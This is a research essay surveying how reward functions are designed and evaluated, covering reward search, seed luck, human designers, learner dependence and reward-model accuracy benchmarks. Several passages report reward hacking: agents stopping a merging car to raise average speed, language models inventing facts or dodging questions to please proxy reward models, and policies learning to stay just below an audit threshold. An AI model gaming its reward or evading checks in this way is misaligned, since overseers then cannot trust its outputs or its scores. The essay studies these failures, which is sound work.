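Feedback from training mattered as much as GPT-4's first guesses. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 rewards written at once, and removing the list of reward components from that feedback cut the average score on the first group of tasks by 28.6%. An earlier method, in which a language model could only fill in a template, did much worse on the harder tasks even though its template used parts of the human-written rewards.

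Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively yet trained much better policies. This is only limited evidence against the fidelity standard, because the human rewards were also shaped proxies for the objective. But closeness to an expert's reward would have been a bad way to choose among the candidates.

### How much of the winner's score is luck

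Two policies trained on the same reward with different random seeds usually get different scores, so a search that keeps the best result tends to keep one that had a lucky seed.

Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, and policies trained on any of them average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. A researcher trains one policy on each reward and keeps the reward whose policy scores highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reward appears to produce policies that score about 68 points. The researcher can correct this by training new policies on the winning reward with new random seeds and ignoring the original score. Five new runs will average about 50 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

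In a real search the rewards differ in quality, so the table adds a case in which their true averages also vary, with a standard deviation of 10. Each value is an average over many searches.

| Search | Winner's score, all rewards equal | Winner's score, rewards differ | Winner's true average, rewards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rewards, one run each | 67.7 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| 16 rewards, four runs each | 58.8 | 69.7 | 65.8 |
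| 64 rewards, one run each | 73.4 | 83.1 | 66.6 |

The last two searches each use 64 training runs. Trying more rewards with one run each finds a slightly better reward here than trying fewer with four runs each, but it overestimates that reward's quality by 16.5 points instead of 3.9. If the noise between runs were three times as large, four runs each would find the better reward, with a true average of 59.8 compared with 57.4 for one run each.

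Dabney and Barto removed part of the noise in their comparison by testing each reward on the same set of grids. Some grids were much harder than others, so with different sets a reward could have scored higher just because its grids were easier.

Ma and colleagues trained five policies with new random seeds on each final reward, so luck in the search should not have inflated their results. But they scored each run by the best of ten snapshots of its policy. If the ten snapshots were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best score would exceed the true performance by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error on average. Although they used ten snapshots per run for every method, this scoring still favours rewards whose training fluctuates more.

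For the Atari games, Zheng and colleagues searched 24 combinations of two settings and reported the best results, while the agent without the extra reward ran with its standard settings. If the 24 combinations had made no difference, the best five-run average among them would still have exceeded the true average by about 0.87 times the standard deviation of a single run. That could account for some of the smaller gains. The robot tasks are better evidence because the researchers did not tune the method to each one.

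Whether luck in training matters depends on whether the searcher wants to keep the policy or the reward. Chiang and colleagues wanted a robot that drives well, and a policy that came out well by chance still drives well, so testing that same policy in new buildings was the right check. Someone who claims that a reward is good needs to train new policies with it, since the next person to use the reward won't get the lucky policy with it.

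### People as the outer loop

Most designers do this search by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 participants from four American universities design rewards. All had research experience in reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could in a version of the food-and-water grid where each life lasted 200 steps. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Everyone received $40, and the ten best would get $10 more.

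Booth and colleagues first checked whether an agent following the best policy for each submitted reward ate as much as one following the best policy for the plain goal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that was wrong for some version of the task. One participant's reward gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy for that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

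The participants' remarks suggest why. Most (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and turned the ranking into numbers. That would be sensible if the agent collected one reward, but it adds up rewards over its whole life, so a small positive reward collected at every step can outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only about 30% mentioned accumulation. Nearly everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn from the goal alone.

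The researchers also checked whether participants had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. They looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least the easier check. They trained new agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with ten runs each. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 lives, or four extra meals per life. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

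The researchers replaced the participants' algorithms and settings with standard ones, so the 68% doesn't show that participants chose badly for the algorithm they were using. Overfitting is one possible cause, but some discarded rewards may have had an unlucky run. Participants tried about four rewards each, and training one neural-network agent took 3 to 11 minutes in the researchers' own experiments, so an hour left little time to repeat runs with different random seeds. In a separate experiment on thousands of rewards, Booth and colleagues found that a reward's ranking for one learner poorly predicted its ranking for another.

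### What the ranking score has to get right

An advocate of the fidelity standard can object that a search for a reward function still needs a faithful function, such as a fitness function, to score the trained policies, because an error in the scoring carries over to the policy the search selects.

The robot study contains two examples of how this can happen. Its score for path following was the share of waypoints that the robot came within a certain radius of. The search tuned this radius along with the weights, and did the same with the radius around the goal in the other task, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier test. This is another reason to trust the success rates in new buildings more. In the second phase, Chiang and colleagues chose the networks by the reward found in the first phase instead of the objective, so a reward picked only because it trained well became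 the measure of success.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not fully match what people want. To train a simulated humanoid to run, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on its behaviour. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and the policy from Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran a bit more slowly but had a steadier gait.

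It is still easier to check the score against the designer's objective than to check the reward, because the score, like a fitness function, only has to rank trained policies, not guide their learning. The designer can score policies directly by what she wants, such as the share of attempts that open the twenty-press lock, without adding hints that might distort it.

The designer can also use a more careful score. Each search by Chiang and colleagues used up to 5 billion rewards, one for every training step, but only about 1,000 scores. A team couldn't judge 5 billion steps, but it could watch 1,000 videos or run a long safety test on each of the 20 best policies.

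The score helps only if it differs between some of the candidates. If all 16 policies in the first round fail to open the lock, the score gives no basis for choosing, and the missing idea has to come from the proposals. The lock's code would have a variable for the number of correct presses so far, and a language model or a person who read the code could guess that it should earn a bonus.

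## How the verdict depends on the learner, the budget and the strength of optimisation

A reward search produces a reward function that trained a good policy with one algorithm and one training budget. Someone who reuses that reward may train a larger network, start from different weights or train ten times longer. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's ranking for one learner poorly predicted its ranking for another, so the search gives little assurance that the reward will train a good policy in the new setup.

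### Adequacy as a relation

Write L(R, B) for the policy that learner L gets from reward R with training budget B. A reward is adequate for that learner, that budget and a distribution P of environments if

E[J(L(R, B))] ≥ c

Here E averages over random seeds and over environments drawn from P, J is the designer's objective, and c is the score she needs. On the twenty-press lock with a budget of 10,000 episodes, the success-only reward is adequate for a Q-learner whose table starts at 1 and inadequate for one whose table starts at 0.

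The trained-policy standard requires specifying the learner (L), the budget (B) and the strength of optimisation (P) before testing the reward function. The fidelity standard leaves out L and B, so its guarantees don't depend on the learner, but they don't ensure that any learner makes progress.

Published definitions of a misspecified reward also differ in whether they depend on the learner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy misspecified in an environment if its best policy scores lower on the objective than the objective's own best policy, regardless of the learner. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified if the policy the agent finds for it fails the user's expectations, which can happen because the user was wrong about the agent. Under this definition, a reward that would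 be correct for the agent the user had in mind can be misspecified for the actual agent.

### Training again from scratch

Algorithms that learn a reward from preferences usually train a policy at the same time. The current policy acts, a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, a network fits a reward to the choices, and the policy trains further on the updated reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the sampler. To test the finished reward, they froze it and trained a new policy, the relearner, from random weights.

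Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In place of a person, a program that knew the true reward made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50. The relearners used the same algorithm and settings as the samplers.

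Samplers with a larger budget scored higher on the true reward, but their relearners, which were trained from scratch, scored lower. Ranking the budgets by sampler score would therefore have selected the rewards that were worst for relearning. The adversarially learned rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze also trained good first policies but did poorly when used to train new ones. In HalfCheetah, this problem grew as the first policy improved.

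McKinney and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed fast running, while the clips from 1 million steps covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A network trained on few clips of the robot stumbling has little basis for scoring them, and a new policy mostly stumbles at first. The sampler didn't have this problem, because earlier versions of the reward had already taught it to run. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the budget changed the series of policies as well as the clips, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

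McKinney and colleagues tested a possible remedy, though only in a grid of 400 cells. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so they did not reveal that the design of the reward network mattered. McKinney and colleagues attribute the effect to the outer half, where the samplers rarely went. A single network's outputs there are nearly arbitrary and sometimes very high, and averaging five networks lowers the extreme values.

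In a smaller grid, the fidelity standard and fresh retraining led to different verdicts. The EPIC distance between the learned and the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners kept doing well. The researchers warn that their true rewards are simple and that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

### Where the learner starts

The policy a learner starts from can keep it from exploiting a bad reward. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to water every tomato in a grid, but the proxy reward also gives it credit for standing on a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. An agent that starts from random weights learns to go to the sprinkler and stay there. The researchers did not see this when the agent started from the weights of a reference policy that had learned to water a few tomatoes in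 another layout, so they used random weights to produce a failure they could repair.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how the starting policy matters in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of outputs and holds a score for each, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training changes the score of output y at the rate

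π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Take the rewards from one of their simulations, 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others, and suppose that the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The policy can end up giving the mediocre output nearly all the time, and from there it improves very slowly.

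If a proxy instead gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average reward is −0.98. The mediocre output's score then falls and the best output's score rises, each at a rate of 0.02. Shang and colleagues prove that the extra time needed with the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. For such a learner with a fixed budget, a deliberately wrong reward trains a better policy than the designer's objective does. The theorem assumes a single question, exact gradients and outputs that share no features.

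They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO on requests that came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The objective counts an answer only if it meets both. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. But Shang and colleagues also found a case where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed. On Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, too, the model made no progress with the all-or-nothing reward until partial credit had produced some successes.

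*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers, gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes, training is slow even if the scores are accurate. A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so the best reward model depends on the starting policy. A method in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* redesigns the reward during training to suit the learner's current policy, so three learners with different starting policies train on three different series of rewards for the same task.

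### Training longer than the repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues begin with a reward that a person wrote and add a learned correction g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and a simulated judge compares its episodes with those of a reference policy. The method then refits g. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy already ranks a pair of episodes correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's. Many bad proxies give too much reward to a few transitions, so a small correction can be enough.

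The repair method was tested on the tomato grid and on simulations of highway traffic, pandemic rules and insulin treatment. In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts the financial cost of treatment first, while the objective is the patient's health. Averaged over three seeds, policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every other method and outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. The other methods included learning a reward from preferences alone and keeping the policy close to the reference policy. All the preferences came from a program with access to the true reward, so these results don't show how well the repair works with human judges.

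Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then retrained policies on the repaired rewards, citing McKinney and colleagues' finding. In traffic, pandemic and insulin control, policies trained with new random seeds came close to the best possible score. When the new policies also trained for longer than the repair had, the pandemic policies improved, but the insulin policies got worse after substantially more training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used.

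For insulin, that is 150 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 1.5 million in total. The researchers had shortened the training to save computing time, after checking that a policy trained on the true reward could still come close to its best score. Whether the reward counts as good therefore depends partly on this shorter training length.

They also prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. This seems to conflict with the insulin result, but the proof assumes an error-free judge who compares every possible pair of episodes, and it concerns the best policy, which a run of 1.5 million steps may not find. The comparisons corrected the flaws that training exposed within that time. Longer training may have led to behaviour that no comparison covered, though the researchers don't diagnose the decline.

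Shang and colleagues' theory contains a similar limit. Suppose that a proxy is wrong only about a set Z of outputs. Training on the proxy then stays within ε of training on the true reward up to time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error in the reward. The model describes each output by a list of numbers, its feature vector, and B is the largest norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) of any of these vectors. With B = 1, each additional unit of training time requires the outputs in Z to be about 22,000 times rarer at the start. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so longer training doesn't have to expose the error. But an error can count as harmless only for a stated length of training.

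### More powerful learners on the same proxy

Before these experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had studied in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) how well proxy rewards work as the learner gets stronger. They wrote nine proxies for traffic, pandemic rules, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid, and trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks scored lower on the true reward, and for four of those the drop was sudden.

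In one traffic task, a program has to merge a car onto a busy highway. The objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway kept their speed, so the average rose, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, but this did not prevent the failures.

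Training time and the precision of an agent's actions can matter as well as network size. Neither Riverraid proxy is among the five, but an agent trained longer on one that underweighted smooth flying first improved on the true reward and then got worse. Letting cars choose their acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. But when Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points in the game.

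Gao and colleagues (2022) studied the same effect for reward models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the proxy and the true reward grows with the amount of optimisation and follows predictable mathematical curves. Typically, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then falls.

A calculation shows how one reward can produce all three stages. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1% are worthless tricks that the proxy scores as 2. A program draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

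| Answers drawn | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The two scores have a correlation of about 0.80 across single answers. With ten draws, the proxy does nearly as well as a perfect reward, which would give 0.91, but with a thousand draws it yields almost only tricks.

The effect of drawing more answers depends on the proxy's error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all answers correctly, so drawing more of them never lowers the true reward. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true reward can improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline first and improve later.

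### Language models since 2025

Recent work on language models often measures the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far training has moved the probabilities of a model's answers from where they started. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies whose errors lie in different places. If a proxy misranks the best answers, the trained model looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Testing a proxy with a short training run can therefore miss errors that would do harm in a longer one.

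The decline can also start almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. The sample is small, but performance fell on all 16 types of task.

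Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that true quality levelled off rather than fell. They trained models from three families on two proxy reward models and used separate reward models as a stand-in for true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain on the proxy came with no matching gain in true quality. Neither proxy checked facts, and the models picked up different habits depending on which one they trained on. One proxy gave high scores to confident details, and models trained on it made up facts about things that don't exist in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other gave high scores to signs of diligence, and its models avoided answering between 67% and 98% of factual questions.

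These studies vary the amount of training or the proxy, but have no faithful reward for comparison. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes one. It trains a model to explain decisions by citing the features that caused them, and compares an exact reward with a weaker checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. A model can satisfy the weaker checker by citing every feature. Training with each reward began from a model that scored 0.731 on the true reward and lasted 150 steps. The exact reward raised that score to 0.871 on problems outside the training data, averaged over two seeds. With the weaker checker, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, and one explanation late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision.

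With the starting point and the number of steps fixed, the more faithful reward trained the better model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) adds that researchers can partly predict a proxy reward's failure without training a policy on it. Its proxies imitate an expert model's judgements, and those that agreed better with the expert generally lasted longer in training. A version that learned only the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps in every round.

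### What a checkable claim needs

For a defender of the fidelity standard, these reversals are the reason not to judge a reward function by its results with one learner. A good result with a small network or a short training run may only mean that the learner was too weak to find the flaw, and the next learner will probably be stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes does no great harm while it is weak but causes a catastrophe once it is capable enough. In one of the paper's illustrations, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot rearranges the world to maximise a random reward.

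The same paper concludes that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. This supports judging a reward by the policy it trains, because a reward can be right for a learner of known strength. The paper also assumes that, given the designer's preferences, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. A designer who trains policies, watches them and corrects the reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, adds such information to the proxy.

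Many designers also know which learner they will use. A hospital that trains one insulin policy and then stops doesn't need a reward that would still produce a good policy after ten times as many training steps. McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who needs a policy only for the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. They object to calling the result a learned reward function, because people expect to be able to train new policies on one.

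The claim "this reward is right for this learner and budget" is checkable only if it comes with a record that lets someone else repeat the training. For the repaired insulin reward, it would look roughly like this:

| Entry | Repaired insulin reward |
|---|---|
| Reward | Cost-based proxy plus the final correction network, frozen |
| Learner | PPO with three recurrent layers of 64 units |
| Starting weights | The reference policy's during the repair, unclear for the retrained policies |
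| Budget | 150 rounds of 10,000 steps |
| Stopping rule | The end of the budget |
| Environment | One simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes |
| Evidence | Three new seeds, scores near the best possible |
| Known limit | Scores fall with substantially more training |

The third row matters because the tomato agent went wrong only when trained from random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the retrained policies as newly initialised with different seeds, which could mean that training started from random networks or from the reference policy. If it started from the reference policy, their test was easier than that of McKinney and colleagues.

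The record should also list every retraining run, including the failures. The second team can then retrain with the same entries and new seeds, and the claim fails if the scores fall well short of the recorded ones. The claim doesn't require a run at several times the budget, but the next user can learn from one how much room for error there is.

Of these entries, the stopping rule is the hardest to carry over to another learner. A fixed number of steps is easy to follow and doesn't require measuring the objective, but it suits only a learner that finds the flaw at the same speed. In the calculation with trick answers, stopping at ten draws is best when 1% of answers are tricks. For a model that produces tricks 5% of the time, ten draws give an average quality of 0.54, while the best choice, four draws, gives 0.65.

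A rule that stops training when the objective declines adapts to the learner. It needs a score that training does not reward, but training can come to reward that score if the same checks are used in training. Wang and colleagues saw an early sign of this when policies trained under a targeted audit learned to stay just below its threshold.

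## Whether accuracy scores for reward models predict the policies they train

Training a new policy on every candidate reward is the surest check, but it takes the most compute. Teams that train language models on human preferences therefore usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs. People choose between two answers to the same question, and the team keeps some of these choices out of training. Accuracy is the share of these held-out choices in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%.

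### What accuracy measures

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores r(y) so that the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

A gap of 1 point then means a 73% chance and a gap of 3 points means 95%, but both gaps count the same toward accuracy.

Accuracy belongs to the fidelity standard, and unlike EPIC and STARC it can be computed from people's choices alone, without the true reward. But it measures less than they do, because two rewards can put all answers in the same order and still rank policies differently. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a reward model gives them the squares of these numbers, 0, 0.36 and 1. Its accuracy is 100% because the order of the answers is unchanged. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average true reward of 0.6, and one that gives the best and worst answers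 equally often has an average of 0.5. The reward model scores these policies 0.36 and 0.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

### Low error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues worked out what a small error on the training distribution guarantees. They measure error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards over that distribution, divided by the true reward's range, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

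They show that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible action in every state some probability. But the rarer the least likely action is, the smaller the error has to be. A language model can write so many different answers that almost all of them are extremely rare, so no achievable error is small enough.

The other result covers larger errors. If a policy has a regret of at least L, and the data give a total probability of less than ε to everything that policy does, then some reward function with an error below ε makes that policy optimal. One such function copies the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's own actions, which it gives the true reward's highest value. It is wrong on less than ε of the data, and the bad policy earns the maximum at every step. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy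 for moving away from its starting point.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth 0. One answer in a thousand is a trick, such as an invented quotation, which is worth 0 but which reward model A scores as 2. A scores everything else correctly, so its average error is 0.002. Given 1,000 pairs of one good and one worthless answer, A would rank about two pairs wrongly. Reward model B gives tricks 0 but scores 30% of all other answers wrongly, giving 0 to a good one or 1 to a worthless one. Its accuracy on such pairs is about 70% if a tie counts as half right.

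When training penalizes KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy is found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(β·score) and rescaling the total to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

| β | A: good answers | A: tricks | B: good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 1.3% | 65% |
| 4 | 89% | 9.7% | 69% |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | 70% |
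| 8 | 14% | 86% | 70% |

With light training, the more accurate reward model trains the better policy. From β = 6 upwards, the order reverses.

The theorem shows only that such reward models exist. Researchers have to train policies to see whether learning from preferences produces these models and whether a policy would learn the tricks in a real training run.

### Policies trained on many reward models

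In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people compare policies trained using nine different reward models. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used each reward model to pick a better and a worse answer from every set. They trained the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answers more likely relative to the worse ones without consulting the reward model again. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, compared the trained models.

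Other researchers have used a reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data, and trained a policy on each with PPO. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and Shang and colleagues both used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

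In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored their policies on nine standard tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

| Study | Reward models | Policies | Judge of the policies | Correlation with accuracy |
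|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 9, with DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 10, with PPO | The other reward models | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 17, with PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without three weak reward models |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | 7, including the true reward | 7, three runs each, with RLOO | ArmoRM | −0.28 on the policy's own answers, −0.51 on others |
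| Shang and colleagues | 13 | 4 language models on each, three runs each, with RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracies from 44% to 77% | T5 in three sizes, with PPO | Three other reward models | Best policies at moderate accuracy |

Shang and colleagues give rank correlations, and the others give ordinary ones. The RewardBench 2 figures are calculated from the scores Malik and colleagues list for each run. A reward model's score on that benchmark is its average over six kinds of question. Most offer one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

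The two values for RewardBench 2 show how much the correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models badly, with flipped labels. The three weakest scored between 6 and 42 on the benchmark, and the worst policy came from this group. Such failures are easy to identify from accuracy scores. Among the remaining reward models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to train worse policies.

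The reason is mostly which language model each reward model started from, since a reward model usually begins as a copy of one. Malik and colleagues started policy training from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had learned from example answers and scored 54.1 on the nine tests. Their nine reasonably accurate reward models built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, started from Llama 8B Instruct, and its policy scored only 54.5. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so a decline later in training wouldn't show.

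The correlation of 0.77 is the strongest evidence that accuracy predicts a policy's quality, because real people judged the policies. But with only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had compared many metrics before finding that accuracy did best. The human preferences in their benchmark and the votes on the policies both come from Chatbot Arena, so the same kind of user supplied both. The ranking from RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error.

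Wen and colleagues' reward models differ mainly in how many labels were flipped. This probably makes accuracy a better predictor of policy quality, because random flips spread errors over all kinds of answers instead of concentrating them in a few that a policy could exploit. Still, policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy had quite different regrets. The 90 pairs also come from only ten policies, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

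Chen and colleagues report a "paradox" in which reward models of middling accuracy train better policies than very accurate ones, but their evidence is limited. The reward models that judged the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than one percentage point above the most accurate reward models under test (69%, 77% and 70%). Judges that are wrong this often can't reliably show that an equally accurate reward model trains worse policies than a less accurate one. More of the tested reward models were of middling accuracy, so the best run would most likely have come from that group even by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models overfit, but they didn't test this on other data.

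### Choosing among answers instead of training

Accuracy predicts answer quality better when the reward model is used to choose answers than when it is used to train a policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 answers per question and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

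This difference is consistent with the calculation about tricks. Sixteen draws include a trick about 1.6% of the time, so reward model A would do very well in best-of-16 sampling, whereas strong training can make the same trick the policy's usual answer. The benchmark's top-scoring reward model built from Llama 8B Instruct also had the highest best-of-16 score of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, 56.4, but one of the lowest scores when used to train a policy.

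### Properties that might predict better

The spread of a reward model's scores may also predict the quality of the policy, because a reward model that barely separates a policy's answers trains it slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compresses the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order. The policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Across the seven rewards tested, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. But the compressed reward model was built to show this effect, and seven data points are few. In a second experiment with four published reward models, the policy trained on the one with the largest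 spread gained the most on that model's own score but not on the true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

The spread of scores also mostly affects how fast a policy improves. After longer training, the policies trained on the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than the policy trained on the true reward, and could decline. A team that trains for only one or two passes might prefer a high spread, while one that trains for longer has more reason to care about accuracy.

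So far, calibration has predicted policy quality no better than accuracy has. A reward model is calibrated if the gap between its scores for two responses matches how sure people are that one is better. Frick and colleagues tested several measures of calibration, and none predicted the votes better than accuracy did. Malik and colleagues test a related property with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers over others. Scores on this part of the benchmark correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other parts did.

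The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on the policy's own answers is a better predictor. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to be poor teachers. Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on answers from the model they were about to train, and this didn't consistently improve the prediction. For PPO, accuracy in comparing top-ranked answers with middling ones was a better predictor. They suggest that mistakes on high-scoring answers matter most because PPO moves the policy towards those answers. Testing more answers per prompt also improved the prediction.

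Shang and colleagues changed the score to ignore mistakes that policy-gradient training can't exploit. For example, if a policy's answers score 0.5 on average and the reward model gives a bad answer 0.3 and a good one 0.2, accuracy counts an error. But training makes both answers less likely, because both score below average. The corrected score usually predicted the true gain better than accuracy did, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't reliably help.

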